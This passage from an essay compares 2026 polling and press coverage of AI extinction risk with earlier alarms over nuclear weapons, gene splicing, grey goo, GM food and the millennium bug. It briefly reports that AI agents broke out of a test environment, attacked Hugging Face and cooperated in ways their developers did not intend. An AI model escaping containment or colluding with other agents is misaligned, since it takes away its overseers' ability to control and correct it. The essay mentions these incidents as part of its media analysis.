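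Two polls are partial substitutes. In another poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war, which each concerned two-thirds of Americans, and a pandemic and climate change, which each concerned just over half. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, so TechCentral.ie was evidently wrong that nobody cares about lost jobs.

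### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters kept changing the question, so no comparable series of polls tracks support for slowing AI down from 2023 to 2026. Two polls taken within a week of each other in September 2026 asked different questions and found leads for restraint of 42 and 17 points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the first, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the second, conducted for Politico, in which 48 per cent wanted a pause to reduce risks and 31 per cent wanted development to continue.

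"Pause" is a stronger word than "slow", so it probably reduced support somewhat. The alternative also differed, because Politico's option for continuing mentioned major benefits for humanity, according to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax, and this gave people a reason to choose it. Politico asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and about half of respondents in every country preferred a pause.

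These were different polls with different samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap. YouGov ran a cleaner test in April 2023, when it randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. A bare version got 57 per cent support. A version that mentioned the 1,000 technology leaders and their fears got 61 per cent, and one that added the critics' reply got 60 per cent. With about 330 people per version, differences this small could be chance. But a poll about a week earlier found 69 per cent support using the version with the technology leaders. That poll placed the question differently, after one about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the letter was fresher in the news.

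Answers about extinction depend at least as much on how the question is asked. *Poll* (2023), published that August by the Miami radio station WIOD, reported a YouGov survey in which 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans thought AI "could someday" threaten humanity's existence. It is much easier to agree that something could happen someday than to be concerned about it. By contrast, only about 12 per cent of the Observatory's participants thought of AI without prompting, in the same month that 46 per cent told YouGov they were concerned.

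Even naming a cause seems to add to concern. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 43 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race for any reason, but 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending it. These results are inconsistent, because concern about any cause should include concern about AI. The AI researchers who gave a higher risk for the narrower question were inconsistent in the same way.

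Reporters can also misstate what a poll asked. An Associated Press-NORC poll in late September 2026 found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that 70 per cent of those under 30 thought it "should be slowed", but the poll had not asked whether it should be. Most people who think AI is developing too fast probably want it slowed, but some may think nothing can be done, or that slowing down would let China win. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but also thought their country must develop it faster than China.

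### Incidents, coverage or both?

Opinion could have changed in September 2026 because AI systems had done alarming things, because the press was full of alarming predictions, or both. O'Connell said the international media was working itself into a "sweat" over extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

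The same pollsters had asked in August, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face but before Coxon resigned, whether AI was having a negative effect on society. Then 36 per cent thought so, and in September 39 per cent did. A three-point increase could be chance in a poll of 1,277 people. The question was also about AI's current effect, so a person who had just begun to fear extinction in 2030 might well give the same answer as before.

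Almost everyone learned about the incidents from the news, so it is hard to separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the coverage. Readers would give a pollster the same answer whether they became more worried on learning that AI agents had broken into a company, which is a reason to worry, or after seeing "10 per cent" in a dozen headlines, which told them very little that was new.

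Timing doesn't separate them either. OpenAI announced six more cases of troubling behaviour on 17 September, the day the Reuters/Ipsos poll began. Comparing people who followed the news with those who didn't would not help much, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to follow news about it.

The split between liberals and conservatives suggests that neither explanation is complete. Both groups could read about the same attack, and Fox News took Coxon as seriously as CNN did. Politicians may explain part of the split, because President Trump wanted AI developed quickly and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted development to stop. But YouGov's comparison covers more than three years, so many of those liberals may have changed their minds well before the summer of 2026.

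## How does it compare with coverage of nuclear weapons and gene splicing?

Before AI developers warned the public about their own work, physicists had done so after building the atomic bomb, and molecular biologists had done so in 1974, soon after learning to splice genes. The physicists' warnings drew far more press coverage over the years, but only the biologists managed to stop any of the work that worried them, and they stopped just part of it for about seven months.

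### The Doomsday Clock and the 1955 manifesto

Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago in 1945. The magazine's June 1947 cover showed a clock at seven minutes to midnight, where midnight meant catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose seven minutes because it looked good to her. The editor moved the hand to three minutes in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. A board of experts now decides the setting each year.

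Both the Doomsday Clock and Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate are judgements rather than measurements. The Clock is more useful to reporters because one organisation sets it on a known schedule and publishes its reasons, so they can say whether its board has become more worried and why. Few people who forecast extinction from AI publish regular updates.

The Columbia Journalism Review interviewed John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for a *Q&A* (2023) the week after the 22-word statement on extinction risk from AI. The Bulletin's Doomsday Clock then stood at 90 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been, largely because of the war in Ukraine. Mecklin said that scientists and policy experts disagreed over whether machine superintelligence would ever arrive, and that the Bulletin's board had discussed the disagreement. He thought the new warnings would be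 useful if they led governments to start managing AI.

Mecklin had said earlier that the Bulletin covers existential issues first, because without a civilisation the other issues won't matter. That rule is sensible if an editor knows which dangers are existential. CJR suggested that the experts' debate was enough to make AI an existential question, but this is a very low standard, since experts can debate a danger that turns out to be tiny. The Bulletin was more cautious in practice. In 2020 Mecklin said that about 40 per cent of its output was on nuclear issues and 40 per cent on climate, with AI among the "disruptive technologies" that might make those two dangers worse.

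The interviewer also asked whether AI developers who raise the alarm are any different from the Manhattan Project veterans who founded the Bulletin. Mecklin saw no conflict, and said the magazine had always published opposing views. One difference is that the founders in 1945 held no shares in a weapons company and had no product to sell, so nobody could dismiss their warnings as advertising.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the best-known warning about nuclear weapons of the 1950s. On 9 July 1955, at Caxton Hall in London, he read reporters a statement signed by 11 prominent intellectuals, most of them scientists. Albert Einstein had signed it days before he died. The signers urged governments to renounce war, because a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project before it finished the bomb, chaired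 the event.

Russell feared a "damp squib", but Pugwash's *Audio* (1955) describes the world's media as intensely interested. McMaster University's *The Manifesto is Released* says the press conference was widely reported, and records acclaim from people who shared Russell's opposition to nuclear weapons and disapproval from those who didn't. Russell later recalled that the people who offered to arrange and pay for the conference had asked him to keep their part secret for the time being. By the standards that critics applied to Jacob Coxon's resignation, this was an organised publicity operation with undisclosed funding, but the funding had no bearing on how powerful the hydrogen bomb was.

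The Russell-Einstein Manifesto resembles the 2023 statement in relying on famous signatures and a threat to the whole species. Its signatories also held very different political views, which made it harder to dismiss as Cold War propaganda for one side. It led to a 1957 conference of scientists at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, which became a permanent series, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). Governments did not renounce war, but the signatories gave scientists from rival countries a way to keep talking, which is roughly what the AI summits have produced.

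### The freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Each side would stop only if the other did too, as in Michaël Trazzi's proposal for AI companies.

The nuclear freeze campaign drew far larger crowds than any march for an AI pause. On 12 June 1982, between half a million and a million people filled Central Park in New York and the streets around it. That autumn, the freeze won in most of the states that held referendums on it. President Ronald Reagan opposed it and suggested that foreign agents were helping to steer the movement. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but neither superpower adopted a freeze.

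*Freezing out the public* (Entman and Rojecki, 1993) uses the nuclear freeze movement as a case study of how the news can keep the public quiet, or even supportive, when government policy goes against a stable majority. It examines the judgements that officials and journalists made about the movement in New York Times and Time coverage, such as whether its members were rational, expert, united or extreme, and whether they had public support and real power. The reporting acknowledged that the freeze was popular, but tended to present its supporters as emotional and inexpert and to play down their influence on policy. Readers could learn that most Americans wanted a freeze without getting the impression that this should affect what the government did.

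A case study of one movement can't show that kinder coverage would have produced a freeze. Reagan had strategic reasons for refusing, and the Soviet Union would also have had to agree. Critics usually complain about coverage of costumes and chants, but the study suggests that a newspaper can also weaken a demand it describes accurately, by treating the people who make it as unqualified to judge.

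AI campaigners have received some of this treatment. Financial Express, for example, called the San Francisco marchers "AI-hating". But whereas the president opposed the nuclear freeze in 1982, the heads of several leading AI companies also said in September 2026 that development should slow down. Slowing AI became a more respectable subject that month, as we would expect if Entman and Rojecki were right that journalists follow the lead of powerful people. The executives' version of the idea, pacing, also got most of the attention.

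Andrew Rojecki went on to compare the freeze with the 1957–1963 campaign against nuclear tests. His dissertation, *Arms control movements and the media*, examines whether the news keeps any space for opposition that does not depend on powerful people, and whether that space affects policy. In his later book, *Silencing the Opposition* (1999), he credited antinuclear movements with mixed success in challenging official claims such as the "missile gap".

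The two campaigns ended differently. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The campaign was not the only reason, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened all three governments the year before. But campaigners also had an unusually good news story, because scientists were finding radioactive fallout from the tests in milk and in children's teeth. The freeze campaigners were warning mainly about a war that had not happened. Congress's quick attention to electricity bills in September 2026 fits the same pattern of present harms getting a stronger response than predicted ones, but two cases are too few to establish it.

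### Nuclear winter in a Sunday magazine

On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan announced a new finding, that the cold and darkness after a nuclear war could kill people who survived the explosions. His article, *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), appeared in Parade, a magazine that came free with American Sunday newspapers. He and four colleagues, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, had adapted climate models to estimate the effects of dust and smoke from burning cities. In their main scenario, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosives, sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal and the temperature on land fell to −25°C, which would kill crops and farm animals. The journal Science published their paper on 23 December, so Parade's readers had the conclusions nearly eight weeks before other scientists could read the published calculations.

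Powell's thesis *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023) describes Sagan's team as "eschewing the normal channels of scientific review". That seems too harsh, because the thesis also mentions an informal review meeting in April 1983, after which the team submitted its paper to Science. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that the journal had accepted it. The problem was that the publicity began before the paper was published, so in the first weeks reporters who wanted an independent opinion had to ask scientists who had not seen the full paper. Reporters in 2026 had a similar problem whenever a company described alarming behaviour by a model that outsiders could not yet test.

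The publicity was planned. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account in Reason, says that the organisers of a scientific conference on nuclear winter had hired the public relations agency Porter & Novelli in April. The conference opened in Washington the day after the article appeared. Powell adds that the firm helped recruit artists to illustrate the frozen planet and arrange a satellite link with Soviet scientists. Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, recalls that Sagan told his audience on Halloween that he wished it were only a ghost story, and that the theory made front pages around the world.

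A box beside Sagan's article suggested that readers write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and Parade promised to deliver the letters. Powell notes how small this was compared with the problem, but it was more than Coxon's thread offered ordinary readers, and it directed them to the two people who could decide.

Three weeks later, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. Although both the film and the magazine were in the news, fear of nuclear war was falling in the surveys that Powell collected, after peaking in 1982. People may have heard so much about nuclear war by then that more detail made little difference, or worries about unemployment may have mattered more. Concern about AI likewise did not rise in YouGov's polls after the headlines of 2023.

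Powell also draws on a 1986 study by Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman, who analysed surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They separated frequent worry about nuclear war from despair, the belief that annihilation was likely and humanity would probably not survive. The two were unrelated. Students who worried were more interested in politics and more willing to take part, while those who despaired were less so. The surveys can't show whether these feelings or the political attitudes came first, but the findings give AI campaigners a reason to be careful with predictions of certain doom. The AI polls described earlier asked about concern, and would not show whether a respondent had moved from worry to despair.

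Other scientists could check the theory of nuclear winter because the team behind it had published its method. By 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had calculated a much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. More recent models have again projected severe damage to harvests. Nobody has published a comparable calculation for extinction by AI that a sceptic could rerun with different inputs, so that debate has not narrowed in the same way.

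### The biologists' moratorium

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a Stanford graduate student, told a summer course near New York that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, who postponed that part of the work after consulting colleagues. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the rest of the controversy from that call. Within two years biologists had an easy way to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into what they called recombinant DNA, which a bacterium could then copy.

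Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in July 1974, Baltimore, Zinder and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment until somebody had assessed the danger or found a way to contain it:

- giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or for making toxins;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

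In 1974, a group of biologists called for a moratorium on two types of gene-splicing experiment and asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" a third, which would put animal DNA into bacteria. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the moratorium an obvious point at which to end or change. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama responded with a 16-page memorandum to hundreds of biologists, promising to stop experiments he was already doing. The AI executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk gave up nothing comparable.

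The letter came out at a press conference in Washington and drew coverage well beyond scientific journals. *Dealing With Experts*, by the activist scientists' group Science for the People, attributes the interest partly to the public's existing distrust of technology after scandals over industrial chemicals and nuclear power. The experts' visible disagreement added to the interest.

About 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The organisers let in 16 journalists, from publications including the Wall Street Journal, the Frankfurter Allgemeine and Rolling Stone, on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting was over. Reporters could use tape recorders for their notes but not broadcast the tapes.

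These terms gave journalists time to learn a difficult subject and spared the scientists headlines about each of their several outbursts. In one, James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA who had signed the moratorium letter, demanded that the moratorium end. But the public could not follow the argument while the outcome was still open. Science for the People sent the meeting an open letter insisting that the public take part in such decisions, and the scientists never formally discussed it. On the last morning they approved a provisional statement allowing most experiments to resume under safeguards, with only about four or five hands raised against it.

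Fredrickson calls the coverage that followed "generally laudatory, respectful". He had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that turned the Asilomar statement into rules, so he was not a neutral judge of the coverage. *Biotechnology and the American Media* (Nisbet and Lewenstein, 2002) gives his impression some support. It analysed coverage of biotechnology in the New York Times and Newsweek from 1970 to 1999 and found it mostly favourable, with an emphasis on scientific progress and economic prospects. Because the study spans three decades and many subjects besides safety, its overall finding could hide more anxious coverage in the 1970s.

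The anxiety was visible in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings in the summer of 1976 on Harvard's plan for a gene-splicing laboratory. The city asked for a local halt while a board of residents investigated. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the government's. The city council, with Vellucci in favour, voted unanimously to make nearly all of the board's recommendations law.

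Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) that they had warned the scientists that others "would step in" if they didn't regulate themselves. The outsiders in Cambridge were less hostile than the scientists had feared. The board is also a real example of the citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wants for AI. Its residents chose to set conditions rather than impose a ban, after listening for longer than any news report lasts.

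TIME put the subject on its cover two months after the council's vote, under the headline "Tinkering with Life". TIME (2013) later described a technique that enthralled scientists and terrified the public. By the time the cover appeared, many specialists had begun to think the danger was smaller than they had feared. News magazines often put a controversy on the cover only after it has become familiar, and readers can easily mistake the date of the cover for the moment of greatest danger.

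### Why did this pause hold?

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls Asilomar "near-mythic", a meeting held up as a model for scientists governing themselves. AI researchers have adopted the idea and also met at Asilomar, in 2009 and 2017. An article on the Center for Genetics and Society's website says that the gene-splicing moratorium was unprecedented, "but it worked". It worked partly because of conditions that the 2023 pause letter lacked.

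Few laboratories could splice genes in 1974, and the people who ran them knew one another and met at the same conferences. Similarly, only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models, but those companies compete with one another and are based in rival countries. The biologists were also less united than they knew. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference and spoke warmly of an undivided scientific community, but Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that members of their delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme.

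Governments paid for most gene-splicing research. The day after the Asilomar conference, an NIH committee adopted its provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and biologists who ignored them risked losing their grants. No funder has that power over Anthropic or OpenAI, whose money comes from investors and customers who mostly want faster progress.

The biologists had also described the experiments they wanted stopped clearly enough that a researcher could usually tell from their letter whether a particular experiment was covered. AI companies had no comparable way to apply the 2023 letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", though they could have applied a limit on computing power.

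Gene splicing involved little money compared with AI, as the usual account says, but some commercial interest was already present. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Stanford filed a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the letter asking others to stop. Berg knew about the patent before the Asilomar meeting. Cobb thinks that if it had become public then, the biologists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly. Reporters writing the respectful stories of 1975 therefore did not ask what the scientists giving the warnings stood to gain, as reporters now ask of AI executives.

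Money soon changed how scientists behaved. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the rules that had grown out of Asilomar while racing to clone the insulin gene. Elements of the rules remain in force despite this breach, and companies adapted to them. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces how local regulation affected the biotechnology industry around Boston, now one of the largest in the world.

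Cobb concludes that the time to debate a technology is before it is commercialized, and that for AI it is already too late to do much until the damage becomes overwhelming. The first claim fits gene splicing well, but the second is too strong, since governments that had spent enormous sums on nuclear weapons still agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere. Large investments make restraint harder and more expensive, and more likely to come from governments than from the people developing the technology.

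### Hiroshima had already happened

Reporters who covered the danger of nuclear war could point to a disaster that everyone accepted had happened. On 6 August 1945 a single bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima, and a year later the New Yorker gave an entire issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors. Sagan, writing in Parade, measured the world's arsenals in Hiroshimas to convey their size, and pointed out that there were fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more to target. Campaigners against AI have no comparable disaster to use as a measure. An article that compares AI with nuclear weapons can convey the scale of the harm they fear, but the comparison is not evidence that AI could cause it.

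Nobody has seen a nuclear war cause extinction either, so the contrast is only partial. Hiroshima proved that one bomb could destroy a city. The claim that thousands of bombs could end the human race required further inferences, and in 1955 the signatories of Russell's manifesto wrote only that a nuclear war might do so. Predictions of nuclear winter came from climate models. The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016) quotes Sagan admitting that the effects of a nuclear war could not be tested by experiment, "or at least, not more than once".

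Both arguments therefore rest partly on observation, but to different degrees. People had seen nuclear weapons work, and the remaining questions were mainly how many bombs leaders would use and what the smoke would do. For AI, the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can leave a test environment and cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. It did not show that a system could defeat every human attempt to stop it or would go on to kill people, and these steps, which matter most for extinction, are still forecasts.

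The gene splicing case makes it harder to argue that nobody should act before a disaster. Pollack called the situation in the early 1970s a "pre-Hiroshima condition", meaning that biologists had a chance to be careful before anything terrible happened. They stopped some experiments because of a forecast, before any epidemic or deaths, since they lost little by waiting seven months and could use the time to design safer bacteria and laboratories.

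The epidemics that biologists imagined gene splicing might cause never came. AI sceptics could cite this as proof that frightened scientists exaggerate, and campaigners as proof that precautions work, but the safe outcome alone doesn't show which is right. Fredrickson argued that people should judge Asilomar by whether the biologists acted sensibly on what they knew in February 1975. He thought they should ignore both the disasters that failed to appear and the discoveries that followed, since nobody at the meeting could have known about either.

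## How does it compare with nanotechnology, GM food and the millennium bug?

People who doubt the warnings about AI often point to earlier alarms about nanotechnology, genetically modified (GM) food and the millennium bug that came to nothing, but those alarms faded for different reasons. The fear that tiny robots would consume the planet faded after the engineer who had described them decided that nobody would build them by accident. The fear that GM food would poison people in Britain faded after supermarkets there took GM ingredients out of their food. Most computers kept working on 1 January 2000 after programmers had repaired much of the world's faulty software.

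### Grey goo

Nanotechnology means making and using things at the scale of atoms and molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one machine copied itself in 1,000 seconds, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. With unlimited raw materials, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler used the name "gray goo" for the danger that such machines might escape and consume every living thing. His arithmetic is right, but the danger depends on whether somebody can build the first machine and whether its copies can find energy and materials wherever they go.

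Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger audience in April 2000 with an essay in Wired, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He worried about intelligent robots and engineered organisms as well as nanotechnology. Unlike nuclear bombs, all three might be able to copy themselves, and small groups might be able to make them without rare materials or large factories. Joy expected computers to match the processing power of the human brain in about 30 years. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, a far broader demand than the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

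British newspapers began covering grey goo in spring 2003, when they reported that Prince Charles was worried about it. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* describes front-page headlines around the world about impending doom. The coverage was welcome publicity for ETC Group, which campaigned for tighter control of nanotechnology.

Many of the articles that followed ridiculed the idea. In May, Kaplinsky (*Nanotechnology*, 2003) called the prince's fears absurd and blamed environmentalists. On the same site, Hazlehurst (*Replicating concerns*, 2003) compared him to Chicken Licken, but admitted that he spoke for a growing number of influential people. The science journalist Roger Highfield (*Small cause for concern*, 2003) told Spectator readers that grey goo sounded like the plot of a science-fiction novel because it was one. Readers who had missed the original story could still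 learn about the danger from articles dismissing it, much as people learned of Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning from jokes about a White House briefing.

Anderson, Allan and colleagues studied British national newspapers from April 2003 to June 2004 for *The framing of nanotechnologies in the British newspaper press*. They concluded that Prince Charles's intervention was the main catalyst for much of the reporting, though it did not determine everything that reporters wrote. *Nanotechnology in the news*, by Petersen, Anderson and colleagues, mentions stories about space elevators, tiny robots that repair the body and better ways to deliver drugs. Scientists also had a key role as sources, according to *Framing risk* (Allan, Anderson and Petersen, 2010), so they could help to define what the subject was about. In 2025 several outlets gave similar prominence to Charles's son, Prince Harry, when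 he signed the call to ban superintelligence.

Prince Charles wrote in the Independent on Sunday in July 2004 that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that self-copying robots would devour the planet. He was concerned that nobody had studied the risks of nanotechnology well enough.

By then the scenario had lost most of its scientific support. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley had argued that Drexler's machines could not work because their "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler rejected this argument, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper explaining that molecular factories would not need machines that could live and multiply on their own. Somebody would have to design grey goo deliberately, which would be difficult and of little use to a manufacturer. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering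 set the scenario aside that summer and recommended research into whether very small particles are toxic.

Grey goo resembles recursive self-improvement in AI, since both scenarios involve a process that speeds itself up, and both depend on the assumptions that the process can start and that nothing will slow it down. But no nanotechnology company was trying to build a free-living, self-copying machine, whereas several AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. Nanotechnology specialists also mostly dismissed grey goo, while many AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 or 10 per cent. The failure of Drexler's scenario is therefore weak evidence about AI.

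### How British newspapers turned against GM food

Soon after the grey goo headlines, the Labour MP Ian Gibson wrote that he hoped the nanotechnology debate would be better informed than the "GM foods furore" (*Prince Charles must not bring his prejudice to the nanotechnology debate*). The prince had also taken part in the GM dispute, calling for a public debate in June 1998.

British customers accepted GM tomato paste fairly well when two supermarket chains introduced it in the mid-1990s. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for Parliament (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), traces the change in attitudes to two events in 1996. In March the government announced that a new form of a fatal brain disease in people had probably come from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". In the autumn, shipments of American soya and maize began to arrive with GM and ordinary crops mixed together. Shoppers who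 had just lost confidence in official assurances about food could no longer tell whether they were eating GM ingredients.

In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. His institute suspended him for announcing the results before other scientists had reviewed them. An environmental organisation arranged a letter from 22 scientists supporting his work, and the Guardian printed it on 12 February 1999. GM food then led the national news for at least the next week. Durant and Lindsey think conditions were already so favourable that a different event might have had the same effect. The same may be true of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

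They collected 1,854 articles about GM food or other biotechnology from 11 national papers between 8 January and 8 June 1999. Eight of the papers campaigned against GM food, some openly and others through the tone of their reporting:

| Type of article | Eight campaigning papers | Three other papers |
|---|---|---|
| News about GM food | 348 | 153 |
| Features about GM food | 136 | 38 |
| Commentary about GM food | 372 | 103 |
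| Other subjects, mentioning GM food | 318 | 54 |
| Other biotechnology | 212 | 120 |
| Total | 1,386 | 468 |

The campaigning papers published more commentary than news about GM food, while the other three published more news than commentary. The campaigning papers' commentary also started earlier. In January, it made up about a third of their articles, when the other papers had none. The count leaves out the Express, one of the most determined campaigners, so the total for the whole press was higher.

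The Guardian and the Independent on Sunday campaigned against GM food, as did the tabloids. The Independent on Sunday demanded a three-year moratorium on developing GM crops. On the day the Mirror called Tony Blair "The Prime Monster" for eating "Frankenstein food", the Daily Telegraph reported that he had given GM foods his blessing. Durant and Lindsey give both commercial and political reasons for the campaigns. The Daily Mail and the Daily Express were competing for readers, and their editors thought the cause would be popular.

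Science reporters wrote about 10 per cent of the news articles, while political journalists wrote 32 per cent. On the two days when the story broke, science reporters wrote none, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science in the Media*. Many readers therefore learned of Pusztai's claim from reporters used to judging politicians rather than experiments. That May the Royal Society reviewed his work and found it flawed.

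### Did the campaign slow GM technology?

British supermarkets began a "mass retreat" from GM ingredients in the middle of March, about a month after the letter. The newspapers probably hastened the retreat, but they did not start it, since the frozen-food chain Iceland had already decided in April 1998 to remove GM ingredients from its own products. Public opinion hardened over the same period. In a survey by the research company Mintel, reported by the trade site Just Food, the share of adults who named GM as their greatest food worry rose from 36 per cent in 1998 to 47 per cent eight months later.

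Editors chose a cause that already worried readers, and the campaigns then increased the worry. Durant and Lindsey do not claim that the press simply created the opposition to GM food. Supermarkets had a strong reason to respond, because they could change suppliers more easily than win back customers.

The halt in European approvals is harder to attribute to British newspapers. The European Union approved a GM crop in October 1998, four months before the Guardian printed the letter, and did not approve another until May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Britain was not among them, and Blair's government still supported the technology. The British campaign may have encouraged the five governments, but each also had its own voters, farmers and newspapers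 to consider.

In Britain, the government and the industry agreed in late 1999 that nobody would grow GM crops commercially until large field trials had finished. Press coverage, consumer choice and political caution together slowed the technology, although no one had shown that approved GM food was making people ill.

GM food caused much less controversy in the United States than in Britain, though Americans were eating food from many of the same crops. Nisbet (2006) used 25 years of New York Times and Washington Post coverage to study why, looking at what kind of journalist wrote the stories and how much attention opinion pages gave the subject. Journalism can explain only part of the difference, because the United States had not had a BSE crisis like Britain's.

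AI campaigners would like a similar result, but they have no equivalent of the supermarkets, which can remove a GM product within weeks if shoppers reject it. People cannot avoid the effects of superintelligence by cancelling a chatbot subscription. Investors and business customers also pay for much of AI development, and so far they have shown little sign of pulling out.

### Repair or false alarm?

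The millennium bug, or Y2K, arose because programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits to save expensive computer memory. A program that read "00" as 1900 could miscalculate a pension, reject a bank card or stop working. A special committee of the US Senate called the bug a "worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in February 1999. The committee also warned that the internet mixed sound information about the bug with rumours and half-truths.

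The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the millennium bug. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists hundreds of faults, but none caused serious disruption. They included late Medicare payments, double charges on credit cards, a degraded spy satellite and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. The Associated Press reported in *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* (2000) that by December 2000 the bug was "just a fading memory" for most people and the $50 million crisis centre had become offices for George W. Bush's transition team.

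People would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs had worked or there had never been much to repair. As with gene splicing, we can't tell from the absence of disaster which explanation is right. To find out, we need evidence about computers that nobody repaired or faults that programmers found before the deadline.

Some countries come close to providing the first kind of evidence. Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person than the United States, and many governments started very late. About 120 countries sent delegates to the United Nations' first meeting on the bug in December 1998, and the head of the American effort thought half of them did not know why they were there. Yet these countries had few serious failures, which surprised the Senate committee. This suggests some of the American spending was unnecessary.

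The comparison is complicated because many of the countries that spent less also had fewer computers. Late starters could use American tools and learn from American mistakes, and multinational companies fixed the systems in their own foreign offices. Some organisations set their clocks back or switched to working by hand, which postponed or avoided the problem. Others kept quiet about their failures. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported because people were embarrassed (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). The committee found 32 countries that had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them.

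In late 1998, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical equipment, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. The alarm about chips was greatly exaggerated, and people knew this before the deadline. There was better reason to worry about software, because programmers found and corrected real date errors, and some of those they missed caused the faults of January 2000.

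The Senate committee concluded that the effort and the spending were justified. But it had urged people to make that effort for nearly two years, so it was not a neutral judge, and Slate complained that its report avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent. The fairest conclusion is that the bug was real, that much of the repair work was necessary, and that nobody knows how many of the billions were wasted.

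If AI development were slowed and no catastrophe followed, it would be hard to tell whether the slowdown had prevented one, just as it is with the Y2K repairs. Publishing the faults that developers find in testing, with enough detail for outsiders to check them, would give later historians better evidence. Reporters covering AI also lack the known fault and fixed date that those covering Y2K had.

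### Does public attention follow a pattern?

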